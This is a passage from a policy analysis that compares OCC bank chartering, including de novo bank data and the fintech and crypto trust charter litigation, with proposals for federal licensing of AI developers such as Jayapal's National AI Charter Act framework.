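The FDIC's *De Novo Banks* (2016) predicted from this research that, if the model was right, the number of new banks would rise as interest rates returned to normal. By July 2023, the Federal Reserve had raised its main rate above 5 percent and established community banks were earning more, but only nine new banks opened that year.

The failed prediction makes low rates a poor explanation for the whole period, though they may still have mattered in 2013, since other obstacles could have grown in the meantime. Jones and colleagues looked for slower changes, using national figures for each year from 1960 to 2023, and concluded that technology had the largest effect. Large banks can spread the cost of software over many customers and serve distant towns through a phone, so a new local bank has less to offer.

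Their evidence for this is suggestive at best. They measured technology by total private investment in computers and software, which grew enormously over those decades, so anything else that grew steadily over the same period could produce a similar result. They also had only 64 years of data to separate eight possible influences.

The study's results on starting capital come closest to supporting the claim that licensing protects existing banks. Under average conditions, the model predicts 182 new banks a year, and 57 fewer when the typical new bank's starting capital is one standard deviation above the average. Regulators influence how much capital new banks start with, but founders may also choose to raise more to compete with larger banks.

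Relaxing the requirements would not have brought the number of new banks back to 185. The study's model predicts 16 for 2023. A large reduction in both starting capital and the general volume of federal regulation would add 13 according to one passage of the study, and five or six according to another, for a total of at most 29.

### The competition objection to AI licensing

Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer* (2024) argues that an AI license would protect the companies that already dominate the field. Tom Wheeler wrote it in response to Altman's 2023 proposal and a similar one from Microsoft. He chaired the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) from 2013 to 2017 and oversaw more than three million licenses to use radio frequencies.

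Wheeler argues that a license by nature excludes others. In his experience, radio licenses limited competition and enriched their holders, who turned that wealth into political influence. The government had attached duties to broadcast licenses, such as promoting a diversity of voices, but the industry persuaded it to weaken or drop many of them, and the licenses ended up protecting the broadcasters' business more than the public.

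Wheeler also doubts that a license for the largest developers would control the technology. People could use openly published models without one, much as someone can run a pirate radio station from an attic. He would instead have a new federal agency hold all AI providers, licensed or not, to standards for the technology's effects.

The OCC can charter one bank without refusing another because it has no fixed number of charters to give out. By contrast, two radio stations cannot use the same frequency in the same place without interfering with each other, so licensing one excludes the other. An AI license could work like a bank charter.

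A license that applied only to very large developers would also exempt most newcomers. If the threshold were the $1 billion a year in research spending that Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest, and applying for a license cost $5 million, the application would cost a developer at the threshold half a percent of one year's research spending. The same amount would be a sixth of the capital of a new bank with $30 million. Wheeler's alternative of standards for all developers could be harder on small companies, because it would impose compliance costs on developers too small to need a license.

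An AI agency could also leave out the part of bank chartering that most clearly favors existing companies. The OCC demands more of applicants in highly competitive markets, because a bank that cannot earn a profit may fail and cost the insurance fund money. An agency concerned with dangerous models would not have that reason to consider how many competitors a developer faced.

This reply is convincing about the cost of applying, but less so about delay and politics. A year's wait would harm an AI developer much more than it would a local bank, because competitors could release better models in the meantime. Wheeler's point about influence is even harder to answer. A few rich companies would have a strong incentive to shape the requirements for their future competitors, and the record of small community banks offers little reassurance about that.

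### Banks and an industry with few companies

Researchers could compare new and established banks because there were more than a thousand new ones. An agency that licensed AI developers might see five newcomers in its first decade. The chance that none of the five failed would be 50 percent if each were as likely to fail as a new bank (12.8 percent), and 78 percent if each were as likely to fail as an established one (4.9 percent). If none failed, the agency would learn very little about whether its screening worked.

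The bank figures also measure financial failure, which is a different kind of harm from a disaster caused by AI. The insurance fund can pay for many small bank failures. An AI developer could go bankrupt without hurting the public, or cause a disaster while making large profits. An official might reasonably charter a group of banks knowing that about one in eight would fail, but could not accept the same odds of a catastrophe.

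The evidence on competition applies somewhat better to frontier AI. If Jones and colleagues are right about technology, scale can keep newcomers out of banking even when the government would let them in. Entering frontier AI costs far more than starting a community bank, so the expense would probably keep out many more companies than a license requirement would. But each company that could afford to enter would matter more. Customers lost little if the OCC wrongly refused one bank when 185 opened every year, but in an industry with five to ten American companies, one mistaken refusal could keep out the only serious new competitor for years.

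## The lawsuits over charters for fintech companies

The OCC may charter only the kinds of banks that Congress has authorized. Since 2017, state regulators and later community bankers have argued in court that it has exceeded this authority. The dispute began with fintech companies, which provide financial services mainly through software, and has moved on to cryptocurrency companies. The courts still have not settled how far the OCC's authority extends.

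### A charter without deposits

A national charter would free a fintech company from many state licensing and consumer protection requirements, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Second Circuit Dismisses New York State Challenge to OCC’s Fintech Charter Authority* (2021). But an ordinary national bank takes insured deposits, so it must also meet the FDIC's requirements. A fintech lender that raised its money from investors might want a charter without taking deposits.

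The OCC had adopted a rule in 2003 that seemed to allow this. It let a special purpose national bank limit itself to fiduciary activities, such as managing money in a customer's interest. Otherwise, the bank had to perform at least one of three "core banking functions," which were receiving deposits, paying checks and lending money. A company that only made loans could therefore qualify. The OCC added the list because commenters had said its original wording, which covered any activity within the business of banking, was too broad.

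In December 2016, the OCC proposed offering this kind of charter to fintech companies. In July 2018, it announced that it would accept applications from those that took no deposits.

### The states go to court

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the banking regulators of all 50 states, first sued the OCC over the charters in April 2017. The OCC then announced that it had not yet decided whether to go ahead with them. A federal judge in Washington, Dabney Friedrich, dismissed the suit a year later, partly because the dispute was not ripe, meaning it had not developed far enough for a court to decide. She was concerned about the burden on the OCC if opponents could litigate "each minor step towards a potential agency policy," Compliance Week reported.

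The OCC's July 2018 decision seemed to remove that obstacle. New York's Department of Financial Services sued over it, and CSBS filed a second suit in October. The Washington court again dismissed the CSBS case for lack of ripeness and standing, but the federal district court in New York let the department's case go ahead. As Jones Day's *OCC Victory in Second Circuit Not a Clear Victory for Fintech Charters* (2021) explains, the New York court accepted that the department faced two injuries, the loss of power to protect consumers and the loss of fees from companies that switched to a federal charter.

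The states worried, for example, that national charters would let fintech lenders avoid state caps on interest rates. New York caps the rates that many lenders may charge, but a lender with a national charter could follow its home state's rules instead. If that state had no cap, the lender could charge New Yorkers more than New York law permits, and the department could not enforce the cap against it.

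The New York court ruled against the OCC in May 2019 and entered final judgment in October. The judgment set aside the 2003 rule nationwide for fintech applicants that did not accept deposits.

### What the "business of banking" means

The National Bank Act lets the OCC charter companies "to carry on the business of banking." The court had to decide whether a company that takes no deposits can be in that business.

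New York argued that banking inherently involves deposits. The OCC argued that the phrase "business of banking" was ambiguous and asked the court to defer to its interpretation under *Chevron* (1984), a Supreme Court decision that required courts to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The district court consulted nineteenth-century dictionaries and the later history of the Act, and found the phrase unambiguous, so it owed the OCC no deference. It concluded that receiving deposits was "an indispensable part" of the business of banking.

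CSBS (2026) later detailed the states' reading in a letter to the OCC. The Act requires a bank's organizers to name the place where it will carry on its "operations of discount and deposit." Discounting was a common form of lending in which the bank deducted the interest in advance, so the phrase suggests that Congress expected a bank both to lend and to take deposits. Legal treatises of the period likewise distinguished banks from companies that lent without taking deposits, which they regarded as merely investing their own money, as any wealthy individual might.

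CSBS also relied on later laws. The Federal Reserve Act requires a national bank to join the Federal Reserve System and become an insured bank when it starts business. Only a bank that receives deposits other than trust funds may apply for deposit insurance. On this reading, a national bank without such deposits could not legally open. The OCC answered that the insurance requirement applies only to banks that are eligible for insurance. Its practice gives this some support, since most of the roughly 60 national trust banks it supervises are uninsured. But CSBS regards trust banks as a separate category that Congress authorized for fiduciary work, so in its view they do not show that a lender can hold a national bank charter without taking deposits.

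The OCC took its list of three core banking functions from a law on bank branches, under which an office counts as a branch if it receives deposits, pays checks or lends money. The law shows that Congress saw each function as part of banking, but it is weaker evidence that performing only one of them makes a company a bank, because a branch belongs to a bank that already exists.

The OCC's reading also assumes that banking can change. National banks were created partly to issue paper money, and they remained banks after they stopped doing so. CSBS replies that Congress itself made that change by giving the job to the Federal Reserve. It also argues that the OCC's logic would let the agency charter a bank that only delivered packages or provided internet access, since the OCC has allowed national banks to offer both services. The 2003 rule would exclude such a company, but the OCC wrote that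 rule and could change it.

The states have the better argument on the statutory text, but less support from the courts than they claim. CSBS says that every court to consider the question has agreed with it, but it relies mainly on three trial court decisions, from 1977, 1985 and 2019. The 1977 case concerned a trust bank, and an appeals court upheld that bank's charter in 1979 after Congress had changed the law. An appeals court also overturned the 2019 New York judgment.

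### The appeals court rules on standing

On June 3, 2021, in *Lacewell v. OCC*, a unanimous three-judge panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit reversed the New York district court's judgment, known as *Vullo* after an earlier head of the New York department. The panel held that the department had no standing because it had not shown an actual or imminent injury.

Fintech companies that took no deposits had not applied for the charter, so none could use it to escape New York law. The court called the injury the department feared "too speculative." It noted that no such company could yet claim a federal right to charge interest above New York's cap (Gibson Dunn, 2021). The department also had not lost fees from any of the roughly 600 non-bank financial companies it supervised. The court found the case unripe for substantially the same reasons.

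The Second Circuit expressly declined to decide whether the business of banking requires taking deposits or whether the trial court should have blocked the charters nationwide. It ordered the trial court to dismiss the case without prejudice, which left New York free to sue again if a company applied. American Banker's *States dealt setback in effort to block OCC fintech charter* therefore suggested that the OCC's victory might be temporary.

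The lawsuits may have kept companies from applying, since investors would hesitate to finance a business whose charter a court might cancel. But without an applicant, the states could not show the injury they needed to get a ruling. The OCC still claimed the power to grant these charters, and companies still did not know whether a charter would be valid.

In December 2020, CSBS sued to block an application from Figure Technologies, a fintech company that wanted a national bank without deposit insurance. The OCC replied that Figure was not seeking the disputed fintech charter, because its bank would take deposits from institutions. It also argued that CSBS had suffered no injury, since the OCC had not yet decided on the application and there was no Figure bank to displace any state's law.

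| Filed | Plaintiff | What it challenged | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2017 | CSBS | The planned fintech charter | Dismissed on standing and ripeness |
| 2018 | New York's Department of Financial Services | The July 2018 decision and the 2003 rule | Won in 2019; reversed in 2021 on standing and ripeness |
| October 2018 | CSBS | The July 2018 decision | Dismissed on standing and ripeness |
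| December 2020 | CSBS | Figure's application and the OCC's preemption rules | No known ruling on whether banks must take deposits |

CSBS's second and third suits show how hard it can be for a challenger to sue at the right time. A challenge to the policy was too early because nobody had applied for a charter, and the OCC considered a challenge to an application too early because the agency had not approved it.

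### The 2026 rule on trust banks

Crypto companies had another way to obtain a national charter without taking insured deposits. In 1978 Congress amended the National Bank Act to provide that a national bank is not illegal merely because the OCC has limited it to the operations "of a trust company and activities related thereto." Here the OCC could cite a specific statute, and the dispute was over what a trust company does.

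A custodian mainly keeps a customer's property safe and returns it, while a fiduciary often decides what to do with it. The OCC considers most custody work non-fiduciary. This distinction matters to crypto companies because many want to hold customers' digital assets without managing them.

In January 2021 the OCC published Interpretive Letter 1176, which set out a broad view of its power to charter trust banks. ICBA's *Flood of National Bank Trust Charter Applications Demands Policy Response from OCC* says the letter was an attempt to end a longstanding requirement that these banks do only fiduciary work, and that the OCC issued it without public review three days before its acting head resigned. The OCC denies that it ever interpreted its rule as imposing that requirement. Within weeks of issuing the letter, the OCC conditionally approved trust charters for three crypto companies, Anchorage,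 Protego and Paxos.

The wording of the 2003 rule remained a problem because it required a special purpose bank that did anything "other than fiduciary activities" to perform a core banking function. Someone could argue that a bank holding cryptocurrency in custody also had to take deposits, pay checks or lend. On February 27, 2026, the OCC announced in Bulletin 2026-4 that it was replacing "fiduciary activities" with the words of the 1978 law, effective April 1.

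| | 2003 wording | 2026 wording |
|---|---|---|
| A trust bank limits itself to | "fiduciary activities" | "the operations of a trust company and activities related thereto" |
| A special purpose bank that does other things must | Perform a core banking function | Perform a core banking function |
| A trust bank that also offers non-fiduciary custody | Arguably needs a core banking function | Needs none if custody is part of, or related to, a trust company's operations |

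The OCC said it intended to "neither expand nor contract" its authority. It had chartered trust banks with non-fiduciary business before and after 2003, and national trust banks held nearly $2 trillion in custody or safekeeping accounts. It believed the old wording could mislead readers into thinking non-fiduciary business was forbidden.

Critics replied that a trust company's operations are fiduciary operations. They cited *National State Bank of Elizabeth v. Smith*, the 1979 appeals court decision that upheld a trust charter under the new law and described the bank's work as fiduciary. The OCC answered that the court had not needed to decide how much else a trust bank could do. It also pointed out that Congress had used "trust company" in the chartering law and "fiduciary" in another section of the Act, and argued that the terms must mean different things. This inference is reasonable but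 not conclusive, because the section that grants fiduciary powers is headed "Trust Powers." The OCC acknowledged this but said a heading could not override the text.

CSBS had asked the OCC to choose between two readings of the wording. One would let a trust bank do mainly fiduciary work, with custody and other services on the side, and the other would let it do mainly non-fiduciary work. CSBS accepted the first as lawful but said the second exceeded the OCC's authority. The OCC adopted the wording without choosing. It said that how much fiduciary work a trust bank must do, if any, was outside the scope of the rule, and that it would judge proposed activities case by case.

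That answer gives the OCC flexibility but leaves applicants and opponents uncertain. CSBS's *OCC Errs in Final Trust Charter Rule* (2026) objects to "unfettered agency discretion" and notes that the OCC finished the rule 16 days after comments closed. The state supervisors also objected that the OCC had kept the core functions test for other special purpose banks. The agency therefore still claims the power to charter a lender that takes no deposits, a power New York challenged in 2018.

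### The bankers' suit

The Independent Community Bankers of America (ICBA) sued the OCC in the federal district court in Washington on October 2, 2026. ICBA is challenging the new rule, the 2021 letter and the OCC's conditional approval in February of a trust bank for Protego, according to the National Law Review's *ICBA Sues OCC Over Crypto National Trust Bank Charters* (2026).

ICBA argues that the National Bank Act allows three kinds of national bank: banks that take deposits, trust banks that exercise fiduciary powers, and bankers' banks, which serve other banks. It says the OCC has invented a fourth kind by chartering companies that neither take deposits nor act mainly as fiduciaries.

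Protego is a useful test case because ICBA alleges that most of its business would be non-fiduciary. The company plans platforms on which customers could store, trade, lend and borrow cryptocurrency. Its earlier approval, granted in 2021, expired in 2023 because it had not met the OCC's requirements for opening. ICBA claims that the OCC paid too little attention to Protego's financial troubles and to how the government would close a large uninsured bank. The OCC has not had to close one for nearly a century, according to ICBA. A court could reject the approval for this lack of attention without deciding what trust banks in general may do.

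ICBA claims a different kind of injury than New York did. It alleges that two of its members, each with less than $2.5 billion in assets, spend more than $1.5 million a year on requirements such as deposit insurance and community lending compliance, and that crypto trust banks do not have comparable costs. It also alleges that the two members have already lost hundreds of thousands of dollars of business to crypto companies with conditional charters.

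This is more concrete than New York's fear of future preemption, and there are now approvals to challenge. But a company with only conditional approval cannot yet operate as a national bank. The OCC could argue that the charters did not cause the loss because the customers left for companies working under state licenses. ICBA would then have to show that the charters had hurt its members in some other way or soon would.

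ICBA has asked the court to cancel the rule, the letter and Protego's approval, and to stop the OCC from using the rule to approve more banks. It has not asked the court to cancel every crypto company's charter, though a ruling in its favor could cast doubt on many of them. In its complaint, ICBA counts 21 trust charters, including Ripple's, that the OCC has approved at least conditionally during the Trump administration, and says at least 13 involve crypto companies.

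Canceling the rule alone might change little. The OCC wrote in its rule that it was adopting the standard in the 1978 law, "whatever the courts determine it to be," so it could continue to approve trust banks under that law. A ruling on what the law means would constrain the OCC much more.

The GENIUS Act may partly help the OCC. It allows uninsured national banks to issue stablecoins, so Congress evidently expected some national banks to operate without insured deposits. ICBA answers that the Act does not cover cryptocurrency business generally and cannot make earlier charters lawful after the fact.

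The Legal 500's *Community Banks File Suit Against OCC Over Bank Charters To Crypto Entities* (October 26, 2026) reported no ruling in the case, and none was publicly known as of December.

### The end of deference to agencies

In 2019 the OCC asked the New York court to defer to its interpretation. It can no longer ask for that because the Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), holding that courts must use their own judgment to decide whether an agency has acted within its authority. The OCC quoted that holding in its 2026 rule but noted that a challenger would still need standing.

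Under *Chevron*, ICBA would have had to show that the 1978 law clearly ruled out the OCC's reading, or that the reading was unreasonable. Now it only has to persuade the court that its own reading is better. The American Banker article *Post-Chevron landscape gives trust bank challengers the edge* (Sanneh, 2026) says this makes the plaintiffs' argument easier.

*Loper Bright* does not decide the case, because a court may still give weight to an agency's interpretation, especially one the agency has held consistently since the law was new. This is probably one reason the OCC emphasizes that it has relied on the 1978 law for nearly fifty years, and why ICBA describes the 2021 letter as a sharp break with past practice.

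ICBA also invokes the major questions doctrine, under which courts expect clear permission from Congress before an agency claims a power of great economic or political importance. This argument looks weaker, because the OCC has chartered trust banks for decades and a court may not consider a dispute over their permitted business important enough for the doctrine to apply.

### Writing the authority for an AI license

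An agency that tried to license AI developers under an existing law would be in a much weaker legal position than the OCC, which at least has a statute authorizing it to charter banks. If the agency relied on a general consumer protection or trade law, it would have no long practice of licensing under that law to cite. The major questions doctrine would also be a serious obstacle, because the agency could use licenses to decide who may build a technology of great economic importance. Congress would need to pass a law that named the agency and gave it the power to grant, refuse and revoke licenses.

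Congress would also have to define what the license covers. The fintech dispute lasted so long partly because the National Bank Act does not specify whether the "business of banking" includes lending by a company that takes no deposits. A law that required a license for "developing frontier AI" could raise similar questions. For example, a company that gives a published model extensive further training might argue that it is customizing someone else's product, while the agency might argue that it is developing a new one.

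A precise definition, such as a threshold of computing power, would avoid many of these disputes, but developers could outgrow it or work around it. Congress could instead define the main activity and expressly authorize the agency to update the technical details. Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can give an agency that discretion, though courts would still check that the agency stayed within its limits. The OCC's example shows that when those limits are vague, an agency can widen a license step by step, describe each step as a clarification, and wait for someone to challenge it.

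The law should also specify whether a federal license displaces state law. Suppose a state requires developers to report serious incidents within three days, while the federal agency allows thirty. A developer could obey both by reporting within three days, but might argue that the federal deadline was meant to be the only one. If the statute doesn't address the question, the developer and the state may spend years in court. Jayapal's framework would avoid that argument by leaving state laws in force. A law that displaces state rules should list them, so that states know which rules they would lose before the agency issues its first license.

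Clear wording on preemption could also help states establish standing, but would not guarantee it. Oregon and nine other states are currently challenging two OCC rules on mortgage escrow accounts, one of which declares that federal law overrides state requirements to pay interest on those accounts. The OCC argues that the states have no injury because they have not identified a bank that has stopped paying interest, according to the National Law Review's *OCC Doubles Down on Its Challenge to States’ Lawsuit* (2026). The states reply that losing the authority to enforce their laws is itself an injury. A state that objected to a federal AI license could face the same dispute even after the agency had acted.

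Courts would be better placed to correct an AI licensing agency that was too strict than one that was too lenient. If the agency refused a developer a license, or ordered it to stop work until it had one, the developer would have an obvious injury and could sue at once. People who thought the agency had wrongly licensed a dangerous developer might have to wait until the danger was imminent or the harm had happened before suing.

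Congress can't remove this imbalance entirely, because the Constitution requires plaintiffs to show an injury. It could reduce the delay by sending challenges directly to one appeals court and setting a deadline for filing them. Delay would matter more for AI developers than it has for banks, because a developer whose license is canceled after two years may already have trained its model and published it. If a court finds in 2028 that Protego's charter was unlawful, the company can still return its customers' assets and close.

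## The National AI Charter Act framework of October 2026

An agency would almost certainly need a new law before it could license AI developers. On October 1, 2026, Rep. Pramila Jayapal's office published a framework for such a law, the National AI Charter Act. It would require every AI company to hold a federal charter, and the government would shut down companies that broke the charter's terms or endangered the public.

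The proposal was still only a framework on November 28, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026), although Jayapal, a Democrat from Washington State, calls it a bill and Common Dreams reported it as one. She was due to discuss it at a conference on December 1, and no bill was publicly known in early December. A bill introduced that month would lapse when the new Congress convened on January 3, and she would have to reintroduce it.

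The framework covers much more than safety, and its origins help explain why. In 2021 Jayapal introduced a bipartisan bill to stop dominant online platforms from owning businesses that gave them conflicts of interest. She announced the charter plan at a September 2026 hearing on Big Tech and surveillance. The witnesses included a former Meta employee, a co-founder of an Amazon employees' climate group, and a mother whose son died after following ChatGPT's advice, according to News India Times' *Congresswoman Jayapal Hosts Hearing On Big Tech And Surveillance AI*.

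### Who would grant the charters

Congress would have to approve any AI company worth $1 billion or more, Broadband Breakfast reported. A new agency, the National AI Charter Authority, would approve smaller companies, oversee compliance, and manage federal testing of AI systems. Charter fees would pay for the Authority, much as assessments on banks pay for the OCC. A bipartisan council of state attorneys general would advise it. Every charter would need reapproval after ten years.

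A company's value is a poor measure of how dangerous its models are. A company worth $2 billion might sell only scheduling software, even though a laboratory worth $300 million might train a model that could help someone design a pathogen. Ball and Ramakrishnan's suggested threshold, $1 billion a year in spending on advanced AI research, would better identify the companies doing dangerous work.

A company's value also changes quickly. If investors valued a company at $900 million one year and $1.1 billion the next, a bill would have to settle whether the company's charter remained valid or the company had to go to Congress at once. The bill would also have to give companies already in business time to apply, or they would all be operating illegally on the day the law took effect.

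### What a company would have to do

Some of the conditions resemble what the OCC requires of a bank, while others have no equivalent in bank chartering.

| Condition in the framework | Main purpose | Closest equivalent for a national bank |
|---|---|---|
| Independent chief safety officer who reports to the board | Safety | The OCC can block the appointment of a new bank's senior executives |
| Board seat for a technical safety specialist | Safety | The OCC judges directors' competence but reserves no seats |
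| Quarterly safety and compliance certifications under penalty of perjury | Safety | Quarterly financial reports |
| Federal testing and approval of high-risk systems before release | Safety | The OCC's non-objection to a significant change of plan |
| Emergency shutdown that federal inspectors can order | Safety | The government can close a failing bank |
| Separate ownership of AI systems and AI infrastructure | Competition | Limits on the other businesses of a bank's owner |
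| Board seats for a union representative and a public-interest advocate | Labor and public representation | None |
| Recognition of unions and a duty to bargain | Labor | None |
| Permission and payment for copyrighted works and personal likenesses | Property and privacy | None |

The certifications would make executives personally responsible for what they told the government. Perjury requires a knowing falsehood, so an executive who made an honest mistake would not be guilty. The threat of prosecution would still give executives a reason to ask their staff for evidence before signing. In The Capitol Forum, Jayapal wrote that executives could also face criminal consequences for reckless or repeated offenses.

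Before releasing a high-risk system, a developer would have to show that it is safe in an isolated government facility and get federal approval. Federal officials and certified nonprofits could keep testing the system once it was in use. The framework therefore combines an entry license for the company with control over the release of its models.

How well that works would depend on how many qualified testers the government could hire. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) raised this problem about a different plan, in which a federal office would evaluate models before release but developers could go ahead if it missed a deadline. A shortage of testers would let untested models out under that plan, whereas under Jayapal's it would delay models that might be safe, because developers would need approval, not just a test.

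The testers would also need a workable standard. Jayapal wrote that the system would ban the deployment of models with catastrophic risks, such as those that could escape human control, contribute to weapons of mass destruction or "facilitate crime." Read literally, the last example would rule out almost every chatbot, since a program that can write a business letter can also write a fraudulent one. A bill would have to specify how much help with which crimes was too much.

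The shutdown requirement suits a model that runs on its developer's own servers. A developer cannot switch off copies of a model it has published, so the requirement might in effect forbid publication. Inspectors could order a shutdown directly. By contrast, Anthropic's proposed legislation would let only a federal judge halt a model, according to Truthout's *Anthropic Proposes AI Bill With 50-Death Threshold Before Models Can Be Halted*.

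### Competition and labor conditions

A company could own AI systems or the infrastructure they run on, but not both. Jayapal wants to prevent chip and cloud companies from controlling the developers that depend on them. Chartered companies also could not take part in search or social media, or own businesses in sectors such as retail, banking and pharmaceuticals.

Amazon, which has its headquarters in Jayapal's district, sells computing power, develops its own Nova models and runs one of the world's largest retail businesses. If the rules applied to the whole corporate group, Amazon would have to separate its models from its data centers and its retail business. Google would similarly have to separate its models from its search business, and Meta would have to separate its models from its social media business.

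The framework would also bar companies from forcing employees to train AI systems designed to replace them, and it would place restrictions on using AI to reduce pay. A "Monopoly Data Tax" on certain uses of personal data would fund direct payments to Americans, which Jayapal calls AI Bonds.

She justifies combining all this in a charter by arguing that the way AI companies make money causes much of the danger. This is plausible for some harms. A company that earns more the longer people talk to its chatbot has a reason to make the chatbot hard to stop using, and testing alone would not remove that reason.

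Jayapal's argument is weaker for catastrophic risks. Her office describes the largest companies as locked in a race to the bottom, but splitting them up could create more competitors and a faster race. A developer that no longer owned its data centers would also have to trust another company to protect its models from theft. She may still be right that a few companies have too much power, but that is a separate reason to break them up.

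Bank regulation has aims besides safety, such as community lending and the separation of banking from other businesses. Jayapal's office says structural separation is built into national bank charters, although most of the limits come from laws on bank holding companies, which the Federal Reserve enforces. The office also says bank charters come with "round-the-clock federal oversight", but the OCC's full examinations of a bank are normally a year or more apart.

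Conditions on ownership and labor would make a refusal harder to interpret. When the OCC refused Wise, the public learned that the OCC doubted the company's controls against money laundering. If the Authority refused an AI developer, the reason might be a dangerous model, a data center the developer had declined to sell, or a dispute with a union. The Authority would have to state which condition the developer had failed, or customers might wrongly conclude that the developer's products were unsafe.

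### A vote of Congress compared with an OCC decision

The difference between Jayapal's plan and bank chartering is greatest for companies worth $1 billion or more.

| | OCC | Congress, for companies worth $1 billion or more | National AI Charter Authority, for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Officials of an agency | The House and Senate, and normally the president | Officials of an agency |
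| On what criteria | Published regulations and a manual | The charter's terms, though Congress could disregard them | The charter's terms and the agency's rules |
| At what stage | Before the bank does any business | Often after the company has become large | Before a new company starts, but after an existing one has |
| For how long | No expiry date | Ten years | Ten years |
| Review of a refusal | Written reasons, an internal appeal, a new application or a lawsuit | A new request to Congress | A lawsuit, unless Congress ruled it out |

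The OCC has a lot of discretion, but it has to follow its published rules, and a refused applicant can go to court. In *Camp v. Pitts* (1973), a case about a refused national bank charter, the Supreme Court held that judges should review such a decision on the record the OCC had at the time. If that record does not support the refusal, the OCC has to consider the application again.

Congress would not be bound in this way. In 2027 it could list the conditions for a charter, and in 2030 it could refuse a company that met all of them or approve one that met none. Members can vote against a company because they dislike its owner or because it has no employees in their state. They don't have to give a reason, and no court could order them to vote for a charter.

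The president would probably have a say too. The Supreme Court held in *INS v. Chadha* (1983) that Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing a law, which both chambers must approve and the president must sign unless Congress overrides a veto. Most bills also need 60 of the 100 votes in the Senate to end debate, so as few as 41 senators could keep a company from getting a charter, or from renewing one after ten years of good conduct.

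Congress might also run out of time. If 200 companies were worth $1 billion or more, it would have to consider all 200 when the law took effect and an average of 20 renewals a year after that. Jayapal could reduce this risk by letting a charter continue unless Congress voted to end it, but that would weaken the ten-year review.

Congress chartered the first Bank of the United States in 1791 and the second in 1816, each for 20 years. It declined to renew the first charter by a single vote in each chamber, and President Andrew Jackson vetoed a renewal of the second. State legislatures chartered other banks one at a time, and the resulting favoritism helped persuade New York in 1838 to let anyone who met fixed requirements open a bank. Congress drew on New York's law when it created national banks. Dayen (2026) calls corporate charters an "old but reliable" method of regulation in *Organized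 Money*, a podcast on which Jayapal discussed her plan. For large companies, though, her plan looks more like the case-by-case chartering that New York abandoned than the method the OCC uses.

There is still a democratic argument for a vote in Congress. Whether a company may build a technology that could transform the economy is arguably too important a decision for an agency. The Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, warns against giving any president sole control over the industry, and a vote would at least divide that power.

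But it would also give AI companies a strong reason to spend money on elections, because each would need the votes of particular members of Congress to stay in business. That would work against Jayapal's aim of reducing their political influence. Congress could keep control of the important choices by writing the conditions into law and letting the Authority decide each application.

### The case for a public charter

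Supporters emphasize that a charter would apply before anyone was hurt and that a company would have to keep meeting the charter's conditions to stay in the industry. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, praised the plan for setting rules and punishing companies that release dangerous products.

Jayapal also argues that Congress has dealt with privacy, children's safety, workers' rights and competition in separate bills, which lets lobbyists defeat them one at a time. A single charter would unite the supporters of these causes, but it could also unite their opponents. A cloud company with no objection to safety testing might fight the whole bill to avoid selling its data centers.

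The subtitle of Dayen's podcast raises an obvious objection: why are new regulations needed if the government doesn't enforce existing law? Jayapal's office answers that the framework would confirm how current laws apply to AI, so judges wouldn't have to decide case by case, and would make breaking those laws a charter violation. The threat of losing the right to operate could deter a company that treats fines as a cost of doing business.

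This answers the objection only in part, because officials who lack the staff or the will to enforce today's laws may also fail to enforce a charter. They might also hesitate to impose such a severe penalty, especially on a company whose products millions of people rely on at work. The OCC has many milder options, such as fining a bank or requiring more capital, and an AI agency would need similar ones.

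### Licensing before a public offering

An October 2026 essay in Common Dreams argues that AI developers should need a federal license before selling shares to the public. The essay does not discuss Jayapal's framework but makes a stronger argument for acting early. Anthropic was preparing an initial public offering that could raise more than $100 billion and value the company at nearly $2 trillion. Its draft prospectus reportedly warned investors of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity."

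The essay starts from limited liability, the rule that shareholders can lose no more than they invested. The state grants this protection on the assumption that a company can compensate the people it harms, through insurance or other funds. When a chemical plant explodes, its insurer can pay the victims. Nobody could compensate the victims of a catastrophe that threatened humanity, so the essay concludes that the government has to intervene beforehand, with licensing, independent tests and the power to halt dangerous work. Warnings in a prospectus might protect a company from shareholder lawsuits, but they don't protect anyone else.

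This is a good argument for licensing, but it applies whether or not a developer has gone public. Shareholders of private companies also have limited liability, and staying private does not make a developer's models less dangerous.

The essay gives a separate reason for acting before the sale. Anthropic has reportedly committed at least $518 billion to computing over the coming decade and cannot cancel about 80 percent of that, roughly $414 billion. Once pension funds and index funds own the shares, tens of millions of households will have an interest in the company's growth, and both they and the company will oppose any attempt to slow that growth.

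Investors in a proposed national bank get their money back from escrow if the OCC's approval expires, so the bank hasn't spent it on a business the government then has to stop. An AI developer, by contrast, could spend the proceeds of an offering on computers and training long before any agency had examined the developer.

However, stopping the sale would not cancel contracts Anthropic had already signed. If the company needed the money to pay for them, a long delay might push it to release products sooner. A public company also has to disclose more than a private one, and the prospectus brought the company's warnings to wider attention.

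The essay proposes that Congress suspend public offerings by frontier developers and then, within a hundred days of convening in January, require a license for any such offering. The license would come with independent evaluation, insurance, and a power to pause training. That power would override the developer's computing contracts. Companies already public, such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, would also need a license for their frontier work.

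A developer could avoid a license tied to public offerings by raising money privately. Some of the largest AI companies have grown that way, so Congress would do better to require the license for training or releasing powerful models. The offering could still serve as a deadline. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which reviews prospectuses, can delay an offering but cannot block one just because the business is dangerous. The essay asks the SEC to delay Anthropic's offering until the company discloses who would bear the cost of a catastrophe and whether its contracts allow a safety pause without penalty.

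### Objections from industry and skeptics

President Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson have opposed restrictions on the AI industry. Democrats will control the next House, but Trump could still veto a charter law. The public is more favorable to regulation in general. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) cites a survey in which 65 percent of Americans, including 53 percent of Republicans, said the government had done too little to regulate AI. The question was not about charters, and many of those respondents might prefer a milder law.

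Critics of AI regulation made most of their arguments about other proposals, but several apply to Jayapal's. The April 2026 Colorado Politics opinion article *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress's court* argued that safeguards should increase with risk and that a program that drafts emails needs less scrutiny than one used in health care or defense. Jayapal's plan follows this principle for testing, which would apply only to high-risk systems, but not for the charter, which every AI company would need.

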